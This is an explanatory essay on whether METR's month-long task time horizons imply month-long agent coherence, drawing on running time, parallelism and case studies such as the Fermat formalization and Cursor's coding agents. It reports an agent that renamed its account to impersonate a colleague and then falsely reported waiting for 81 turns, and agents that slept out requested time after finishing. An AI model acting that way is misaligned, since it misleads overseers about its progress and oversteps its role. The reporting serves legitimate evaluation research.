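# Whether month-long human tasks require month-long agent coherence

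## Human task time, agent running time and the length of a single session

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called a harness, that lets it act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model declares the work done or the budget runs out. People often measure agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. The standard measure is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. An agent with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

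METR's time horizon measures how long tasks take people. Horizons have grown from a couple of seconds in 2019 to roughly a working week in late 2026, and METR's forecasts have long used one month, which it counts as 167 working hours, as their landmark. How long the agent takes, and how much of the work it must do coherently in a single run, are separate quantities that METR's calculation doesn't include. Many readers nevertheless take a one-month horizon to mean that the agent works alone for a month, and so must stay coherent for that long, keeping to one goal and acting in the fourth week consistently with what it did and learned in the first.

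### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, when the rules have to be guessed from examples, takes just under an hour. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, with a target of 30 times the original speed, takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

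METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. An ordinary average would be about 25% higher. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human timings and used their own estimates.

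The agents then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure; where a task yields a graded score, a threshold at the level of human performance decides. For each agent the researchers fitted the curve

$$p_{\text{success}}(\text{agent}, \text{task}) = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

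Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted for each agent. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is *σ*(0), or 50%, so *h* is the agent's time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula doesn't include the agent's running time, so an agent that takes ten minutes to solve a task that takes humans eight hours gets the same credit as one that takes three days, provided both finish within the limits of the test.

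An agent with a horizon of one month can still fail at shorter tasks, and the slope *β* determines how often. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. Taking a factor of five gives *β* = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86 with natural logarithms. With that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about 33 hours and a 12% chance of completing one ten times as long as its horizon.

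A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still solve some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved around a third and always failed around a third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third. Something other than length separates the tasks it always solved from those it always failed, and the horizon averages over that difference.

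The formula also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so every tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to the straight line elsewhere, so it rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. The flat range covers tasks far shorter than month-long work, but a good fit at several hours does not prove a good fit at several weeks.

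Ngo (2023) proposed measuring AI systems by human task time before METR did. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do each task.

### Whose hours, and what counts as one task

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though it is commonly read as the length of time that agents can act autonomously. METR has corrected that reading more than once, including on its page of measurements. In January 2026, it published clarifications by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, who wrote that the time horizon of agents is "the amount of serial human labor they can replace" at a 50% success rate, and that agents are usually much faster than people when they do solve a task.

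METR's human task times come from contractors who know their trade but have never seen the project before, which is unusual for month-long work. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues took a small set of real changes to METR's own code, contractors needed five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratio held for longer work, 167 contractor hours would correspond to between nine and 33 hours for a person who already knew the project. The ratio would probably be smaller, since a newcomer gets to know the project over a month, but part of a "month-long" task would still be time spent learning the project.

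METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide up the problems with no loss. Searching for a few facts in a text of ten million words does not count as a single long task for the same reason. METR's example of a real multi-hour task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

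Without such a rule, the horizon would mean very little, because anyone could raise it by combining small tasks. The rule is also the best support for the coherence reading. If METR admits only tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones, then an agent that completes a month-long task has presumably carried something forward throughout. But the rule excludes only work that people can *trivially* split into independent pieces. A large program that a good engineer could divide among colleagues after a few days of design still counts as one task, and its length is still the sum of everyone's hours, as if one person had worked them in turn. "Serial human labour" therefore describes how the human in the comparison did the work, which may not have been the only way to do it.

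### Five quantities that "length" can mean

Suppose a software project takes one human expert 167 working hours. Four agents do the same project in parallel, each working through five consecutive three-hour sessions. A session is one continuous run that starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and ends when the run stops or another replaces it. These figures are invented to distinguish human task time, agent running time and session length.

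| Quantity | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour hours | The working hours that one human expert needs for the task | 167 hours |
| Human calendar time | The time from that person's first day to the last, with nights and weekends | About a month |
| Agent wall-clock time | The time on a clock from the start of the agents' work to its end | 15 hours |
| Total agent work | The running time of all the agents, added together | 60 hours |
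| Longest session | The longest single run from a fresh context | 3 hours |

METR's horizon belongs in the first row. The "month" in "month-long task" comes from the second row, and it assumes eight-hour working days, about 21 of which make up 167 hours. A single agent working at human speed without a break would get through 167 hours of work in one week.

The longest session cannot exceed the wall-clock time, and the wall-clock time cannot exceed the total agent work as long as at least one agent is always running. There is no such constraint between human labour hours and any of these three agent quantities. Their relationship is empirical. It depends on the agents, the harness and the task, and may well change from one model to the next.

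The last row matters most for coherence, and people often leave it out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, distinguishes an attempt at a task from a session because one attempt may span several sessions, provided that the state of the work is preserved between them. The project in the example must still be consistent across 15 hours, so its parts must fit together and the fifth session must not undo the work of the second. It is still an open question how much of this consistency must be maintained within a single session and how much can be maintained through files, notes and tests.

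Agents also waste running time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, which includes tool calls, tokens, wall-clock time and sessions. Repeated failures can inflate the realised horizon, turning a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one case, an agent in a simulated software company had a task that required a handful of steps: ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, after 22 minutes and 98 actions, the agent had copied nothing.

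A long run may mean that the task is demanding or that the agent has lost its way, and the duration alone is not enough to determine which. A contractor's recorded time is also a realised horizon, since it includes wrong turns, time spent reading manuals and second attempts. METR says that agents are faster largely because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a person would write and rewrite. A month-long task could strictly require considerably fewer steps than a human's month suggests.

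### Where horizons stood in November 2026

In early 2025, the longest horizon that Kwa and colleagues reported was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3. Their long-run trend was a doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Simple extrapolation of that trend gave a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer support measurements above 16 hours.

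METR responded by adding new tasks in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of these would take people far longer than the old tasks, and others are more open-ended, where models do worse when the work calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, which matches the pace that *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's previous update, found in early 2026, compared with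 about threefold a year before 2024.

The time horizon has to double a little more than twice to go from a 40-hour work week to a 167-hour work month. At the current pace, that would take seven or eight months, which puts a one-month horizon in 2027.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Cotra reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Part of the uncertainty arises because human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic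 error as large as the typical variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a shift of that size would move the arrival of the one-month horizon by little more than four months.

### From a month of work to a month of coherence

The confusion between human time and running time comes partly from vocabulary. Chen and colleagues correctly define the horizon in human time, but they also call it "autonomy time", which invites the reading METR rejects. An older example is a reply under Ngo's post, which its writer calls haphazard. It allows 10,000 seconds for a day (eight hours alone come to 28,800) and supposes that the *t* in t-AGI starts at one second and grows tenfold every year and a half. It concludes that "coherence over multiple days" is six or seven years away. The reply thus uses arithmetic about task length in human time to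 draw a conclusion about how long a machine can keep to a plan. Elsewhere in the same discussion, a version of the t-AGI comparison rules out this inference by limiting the time humans get but not the time AIs get.

Product launches also bring claims about the length of a run, measured in tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review written after early access to the model, praised it for staying coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. That claim may be true and impressive, but it gives no human completion time, and the number of tokens is a weak guide to difficulty. Wang and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, a test in which agents manage a simulated vending business, where runs pass 20 million tokens although each decision is simple.

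A more capable model can finish tasks sooner, so running time can be a misleading measure of capability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of computer use in which the new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Still, there are reasons to infer long coherence from long tasks. Ngo expected a one-month AGI to beat humans at "coherently carrying out medium-term plans", and thought this would be hard because longer episodes take a model further from anything in its training. METR's rule against stapled tasks also gives some support to the inference. With its usually unstated assumptions included, the argument has five premises. The first only restates the definition of the horizon. The other four are claims about agents and about work, and the conclusion depends on all of them.

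1. An agent with a one-month horizon completes, about half the time, tasks that take a human expert 167 working hours.
2. An agent needs about as much time for a task as a human does.
3. Agents cannot shorten such a task by working on parts of it at the same time, and cannot turn it into a series of separate short tasks.
4. A new session cannot take over from an old one without losing something that the work depends on.
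5. Nothing outside the session reliably catches its errors, so the session itself must stay consistent from beginning to end.

Conclusion: an agent with a one-month horizon must be able to stay coherent for a month in a single session.

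## How working speed shortens an agent's run

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This weakens the argument for month-long coherence, which assumes that an agent needs about as much time for a task as a human does. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and with the company that runs the model. How much time an agent would save on a month of human work depends on what takes up that month.

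### What an agent's running time consists of

If a single agent takes *n* steps one after another, each consisting of a command from the model and a result from the harness, its wall-clock time is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i + w_i)$$

where *g* is the time the model spends generating a step and *w* is the time it then waits for the result. Generation time is roughly the number of tokens divided by the number the model produces per second, so long reasoning can make a step slow even when the model is fast. Waiting ranges from a fraction of a second for reading a file to hours for an experiment and days for a colleague's reply.

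An agent that needs 600 steps, each with 20 seconds of generation and 10 seconds of waiting, finishes in five hours. Doubling its generation speed would cut that to three hours and 20 minutes. Halving the number of steps would cut it to two and a half hours, because each skipped step saves waiting time as well as generation time.

METR gives two reasons for agents' speed, corresponding to *n* and *g*. Agents take fewer actions, partly because they need to look up fewer things, and many also write code much faster than human engineers.

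The comparison covers only successful runs. Failed runs can be long, as when one agent sent its question to the wrong person and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A project that needs several attempts will therefore take longer than the speed of a successful run suggests.

### A month of work with 40 hours of waiting

Suppose that 127 of the 167 human hours in a month-long task are thinking and typing, and the other 40 are waiting for experiments. An agent that thinks and types *s* times faster than the human, but has to wait just as long for the experiments, needs

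$$T(s) = \frac{127}{s} + 40 \text{ hours.}$$

| Speed at thinking and typing | Thinking and typing | Waiting | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 127 hours | 40 hours | 167 hours | – |
| 3 times faster | 42.3 hours | 40 hours | 82.3 hours | 2.0 times |
| 10 times faster | 12.7 hours | 40 hours | 52.7 hours | 3.2 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.3 hours | 40 hours | 41.3 hours | 4.0 times |
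| Unlimited speed | 0 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours | 4.2 times |

An agent that thinks and types ten times faster finishes the run only 3.2 times faster, because 40 hours of the run are spent waiting and no increase in speed can shorten them. At ten times the speed, waiting takes up three quarters of the run. Halving the waiting would then save 20 hours, compared with 12.7 hours from making the model infinitely fast.

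Still, 52.7 hours is a little over two days for an agent that works around the clock. The 40 hours of waiting also strain coherence less than 40 hours of work would, because an agent waiting for an experiment adds no text to its context window unless it keeps checking on progress.

The example may understate how long the agent has to wait. A person who starts an experiment in the evening and reads the results the next morning may log no working hours while it runs, but an agent that works through the night has to wait the whole time.

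Faster hardware, a smaller experiment or a better arrangement of tools can shorten some waits by cutting the time spent on computation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, give an example of rearranging tools in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. When someone edits a file, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, even if the edit changes only a theorem's proof and not its statement. In projects with many agents, changes then have to go through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck. Prove2Me, a platform for such projects, stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so an agent can build on a statement that nobody has proved yet, and the platform checks each proof against only the statements it uses.

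Waiting for people is harder to shorten. METR launches about 1,000 runs to evaluate a new model, and in theory these could finish in about a day. But the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment and tasks need repairs and several people have to review suspicious runs by hand. Some tasks also have a fixed duration, such as running a business for three months, and a faster model doesn't shorten these at all.

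### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. It was a candidate in a US government competition for signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

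The model reviewed the literature, tested ideas by calculation and experiment, and built a program that carries out the full attack. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several agents worked on it together, though Anthropic doesn't say how many agents or sessions there were. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to exploit it. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography worked with the agents over a week, mostly advising them on things like how to keep track of ideas.

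The agents thus needed two and a half days to find an attack that expert reviewers had missed. We can't calculate a speed-up factor from this, because nobody has measured how long a person would need to find the same attack. We can't use the two years of review as that figure, since the reviewers didn't find the attack and nobody has counted their hours.

For a second attack in the same announcement, human checking took longer than the model's work. Mythos Preview spent a week improving the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The attack requires 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, so nobody can run it to test it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it, though they were not cryptographers and experts might have been faster. If the project counts as finished only when people trust the result, an infinitely fast model would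 have saved about one week out of five. There was much less of this delay with the HAWK attack because the agents could test it by running it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which means rewriting its proof so that a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Reports such as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* are based on an announcement by Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

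According to Anthropic's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run started in the early hours of 7 August and reached the final theorem at 10 p.m. on 17 August, after about 260 hours. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician at Imperial College London who leads the human project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code himself and confirmed in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof checks out.

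Anthropic says "dozens" of agents worked on the Fermat run but doesn't give the number of sessions. For an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, it reported two sessions and about 60 subagents. The Fermat agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 6,400 per second over the whole run. If there were 60 agents, each would have had to produce more than 100 tokens per second, day and night. The 11-day length therefore reflects both the speed and the number of agents, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

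The 11 days also don't include all of the work. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, came from earlier attempts in which the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one. After the run, the team spent two days recompiling everything as an independent check. A clean build of the proof takes five hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, and a faster model would not shorten it. During the run, the agents avoided most of that wait because Prove2Me let them check each theorem separately.

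Buzzard's project has £1 million in funding for the five years from October 2024 to September 2029. That is about 166 times as long as Claude's 11 days, but the two projects differ in scope. Claude proved everything down to the axioms, while Buzzard had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. But his project is also meant to add general definitions to Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and to produce a document with which people can explore the modern proof. Claude's proof does neither. About two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files repeat statements from other files word for word, and most of its major theorems cover only the special cases that the argument needs. The five years are also planned calendar time, and nobody knows how many working hours the human project would have taken, so the factor of 166 does not measure how much faster Claude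 works.

Adding the new material to Mathlib would mean waiting for people again. The Next Web reports that the library has around 3,000 open contributions and does not accept reviews by AI, and that its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code.

The timeline also shows that the agents badly underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but they finished it that evening. The project had estimated one step at "weeks", but on the tenth day an agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

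### When an agent fills the time it is given

If capable agents finish quickly, a long run is poor evidence of capability. An agent may also run for a long time because someone asked it to. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents work for a set duration, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks range from exam questions to software engineering and automated research.

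Each agent attempted each task three times from a fresh start, with an added instruction to work for a full set period, such as five or 20 minutes. The longest requested time for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, and requested times across all tasks ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits. Agents could check a clock, and a timer they couldn't access recorded when they stopped.

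| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times more | Tasks with the same score at the shortest and longest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 64% |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to work. It overran 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained when each ran in the other's harness, so it comes mainly from the models.

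Astra kept to the requested time far better, but it often had nothing left to do. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished on time on tasks that required it to act, such as using a computer or reproducing research. They counted an agent as still working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run, or if a job the task needed was running. Only 11 of the 49 runs qualified. In 24, Astra was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then used a command to sleep until the time was up. Sleeping is a reasonable response to an instruction to keep working on a finished task, but it means that the length of the run doesn't measure the work done.

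Extra time seldom improved the results. Astra ran about 12 times longer when asked for the longest runs than for the shortest, yet its score rose on only 23% of tasks, and the other two agents did about the same. But on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour. Fable also responded much more to the requested time on open-ended work, such as optimizing a program, where there is always something left to improve.

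The agents were no better at predicting how long they would take when nobody set a duration. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Depending on the agent, 63% to 83% of forecasts were too high, as in the Fermat run.

Each agent attempted each task only once per requested duration, so the result for any single task depends partly on chance. Only four of the 222 tasks had a requested duration longer than 8.3 hours, so the results don't establish how agents would use several days.

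## How much of a month's work can be done at the same time

The Fermat run took 11 days partly because dozens of agents worked on it at once. If agents can divide up a month-long task, no single agent has to do all of it. The best-known objection comes from Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which draws on his experience managing a large software project at IBM.

Brooks argued that the man-month is a misleading unit. Ten people working for one month cost as much as one person working for ten months, but they usually get less done. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to communicate, as they can when reaping wheat. At the other extreme, bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women take part. Most programming falls in between, because people can divide it but then have to keep the parts consistent.

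If every worker has to coordinate with every other, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. That makes six pairs for four workers, 190 for 20 and about 450,000 for 950. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

METR's horizon excludes time spent on coordination because it is based on the hours one person takes working alone. METR pointed out in January 2026 that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most months-long tasks people do require collaboration. A team that takes on a 167-hour task must do the same 167 hours of work and also spend time coordinating.

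### How the longest chain of steps limits a team

Some steps in a project can't start until others have finished. The longest chain of such steps is the critical path. Suppose a project contains *W* hours of work in total and *D* hours on the critical path, and *p* equally capable workers share it. If nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start, the time *T* they need lies between two limits:

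$$\max\left(\frac{W}{p},\, D\right) \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{W-D}{p} + D$$

The lower limit holds because *p* workers can do at most *p* hours of work in an hour, and extra workers can't shorten the longest chain. The argument for the upper limit goes back to Ronald Graham's work on scheduling in the 1960s. Whenever a worker is idle, every step that is ready is already under way, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can happen for at most *D* hours in total. In the worst case, only one worker is busy during those hours, and all *p* workers share the other *W* − *D* hours of work equally.

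Suppose a month-long task takes one person 167 hours and has a critical path of 40 hours, meaning that its longest chain of dependent steps takes 40 hours. Twenty workers would need at least 40 hours to finish it, even though 167 divided by 20 is only 8.35. The upper limit is about 46 hours, which is the 40-hour chain plus the other 127 hours divided among the 20 workers. No number of workers could finish the task more than 4.2 times as fast as one person alone.

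Agents three times faster than people at every step would also shorten the critical path, from 40 hours to about 13, and 20 of them working in parallel would finish in at most 15.5 hours. If the critical path consists of waiting for experiments, neither faster agents nor more of them will shorten it.

The limits are optimistic because they assume that everyone knows all the steps in advance, any worker can do any step equally well, no step fails, and communication takes no time. The last column below changes only the assumption about communication, adding one hour of discussion for every pair of workers, during which neither does anything else.

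| Workers | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper limit with an hour of discussion per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 hours | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| 2 | 83.5 hours | 103.5 hours | 104.5 hours |
| 4 | 41.8 hours | 71.8 hours | 74.8 hours |
| 10 | 40 hours | 52.7 hours | 61.7 hours |
| 20 | 40 hours | 46.4 hours | 65.4 hours |
| 100 | 40 hours | 41.3 hours | 140.3 hours |

If every pair of workers spends an hour talking, the upper limit on how long the project could take is lower for a team of ten than for a team of 20, and 100 workers may take almost as long as one. The team of 20 would spend a total of 380 working hours talking, more than twice the hours of work in the project.

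Agents can avoid some of the overhead of working in a team. Copies of the same model start with the same general knowledge, and a thousand of them can read one document at once. But each copy still has to learn the state of the project, and every message takes up room in an agent's context window. If 20 workers report to a planner instead of to each other, they need 20 communication links instead of 190.

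### Cursor's hundreds of coding agents

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran into Brooks's problem in early 2026 when it put hundreds of agents on single software projects that usually take human teams months. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first two ways of organising the agents failed.

At first, all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, using a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and some changed the file without acquiring the lock. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got through only as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

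Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents started avoiding hard tasks and making small, safe changes instead. None took responsibility for a difficult feature from beginning to end, and work went on for long periods without progress.

The third design gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for specific areas. Workers each took one task, completed it without communicating with other workers, and added their changes to the shared code. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began fresh. Cursor also tried an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused delays and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

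With this design, the agents built a web browser from scratch in just under a week, writing more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Hundreds of workers added changes to the same version of the code with few conflicts. Another project took over three weeks to replace the framework behind Cursor's interface, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000.

The quality of the results is less clear. Lin gives a screenshot of the browser and the size of its code, but no results on standard browser tests. A better design might not need many of the million lines. The interface project had passed Cursor's automated tests but still needed careful review. Cotra lists writing a browser as one of several very well-specified projects that agents completed imperfectly, but better than most people expected. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, credits the browser to "thousands of parallel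 agents", presumably the total over the week.

Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor's researchers found that an AI system could mostly keep working for days without drifting from its task. This finding applies to the whole system of planners, workers, judges and shared code, and doesn't show that any one agent stayed coherent for a week. Workers didn't need to know the whole plan, and Lin says the system still needs periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision.

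### A search of DNA databases in 21 hours

A database search is much easier to divide than a browser, whose parts have to work together. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology group. Agents had searched for unknown systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

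Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists gave agents one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and did each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. This took 949 sessions and 21.5 hours, with no human input along the way.

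The sessions used 215.6 million tokens, an average of about 227,000 each. If the agents generated all of these tokens, a single agent producing 100 per second would have needed 25 days. On that assumption, the search did nearly a month of continuous agent work in less than a day, although no session needed to last anywhere near a month. On average, about 28 agents would have been generating text at once, so "950 agents" does not necessarily mean that 950 were working at the same time.

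The find came from a short side investigation. An agent reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern, which it said it could see "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Those steps had to happen in order, but they were a small part of the search. Most of the rest was looking in other places, which agents could do at the same time.

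Scientists dispute whether the finding was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the finding matched the team's work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) adds that Mario Rodríguez Mestre and his colleagues at Copenhagen had studied these enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published their findings. Anthropic says it knew of no published description of the system and did not train Claude on users' conversations. It acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself.

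The four years also can't be compared directly with the 21 hours, because nobody has said how many hours the Copenhagen team spent finding the pattern, and the agents did not find out what the system does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that one biologist objected to the claim in a widely shared post. The biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that discovery means working out its function. That requires laboratory experiments, some of which depend on the results of others. The search may therefore have sped up the part of the research that was easiest to divide, without shortening most of the critical path.

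### Many attempts at the same task

Cursor and Anthropic gave different agents different work. Agents can also attempt the same task independently, with someone keeping the best result. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. Making more attempts raises the chance of success but doesn't shorten the work, because each attempt has to go from beginning to end. If one agent needs 60 hours for a task, 100 agents trying it separately also need about 60 hours.

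Repeated attempts also help only on tasks where the outcome varies. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks of around two hours, so even unlimited attempts would have raised its success rate to only about two thirds. But repeated attempts can still help a lot. Cotra reports that, of the 19 software tasks METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. More attempts would have helped on the ten it solved unreliably, provided that a checker could recognise the successful ones.

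In November 2024, METR compared people and agents under fixed time limits on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. METR had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. An agent given eight hours could use them for one long run or for 16 half-hour runs, with only the best run counting. Choosing the best run was easy because every attempt ended with a numerical score. The agents of the time generally did better with many short runs than with one long one.

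With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, which for people meant the best of several eight-hour attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, explains that people got little done in the first two hours but kept making progress afterwards, while agents improved almost immediately and then tended to get stuck in loops.

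Restarting after a short run thus worked around the agents' poor coherence, but it stopped helping when the problem rewarded hours of accumulated progress. These results are now out of date. METR included RE-Bench's problems in the task suite it uses to measure time horizons, and Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours on that suite in early 2026. But longer runs still don't help consistently, and even GPT-6 Astra seldom scored higher when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked it to work longer.

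Independent attempts are most useful when agents might take different approaches. During the attack on HAWK, one agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work. A single agent that dismissed it could have spent much longer on worse ideas.

### When a team does worse than one agent

Adding agents can also lower the chance of success. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers, mostly at Google, gave both the same instructions, tools and total amount of computation, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

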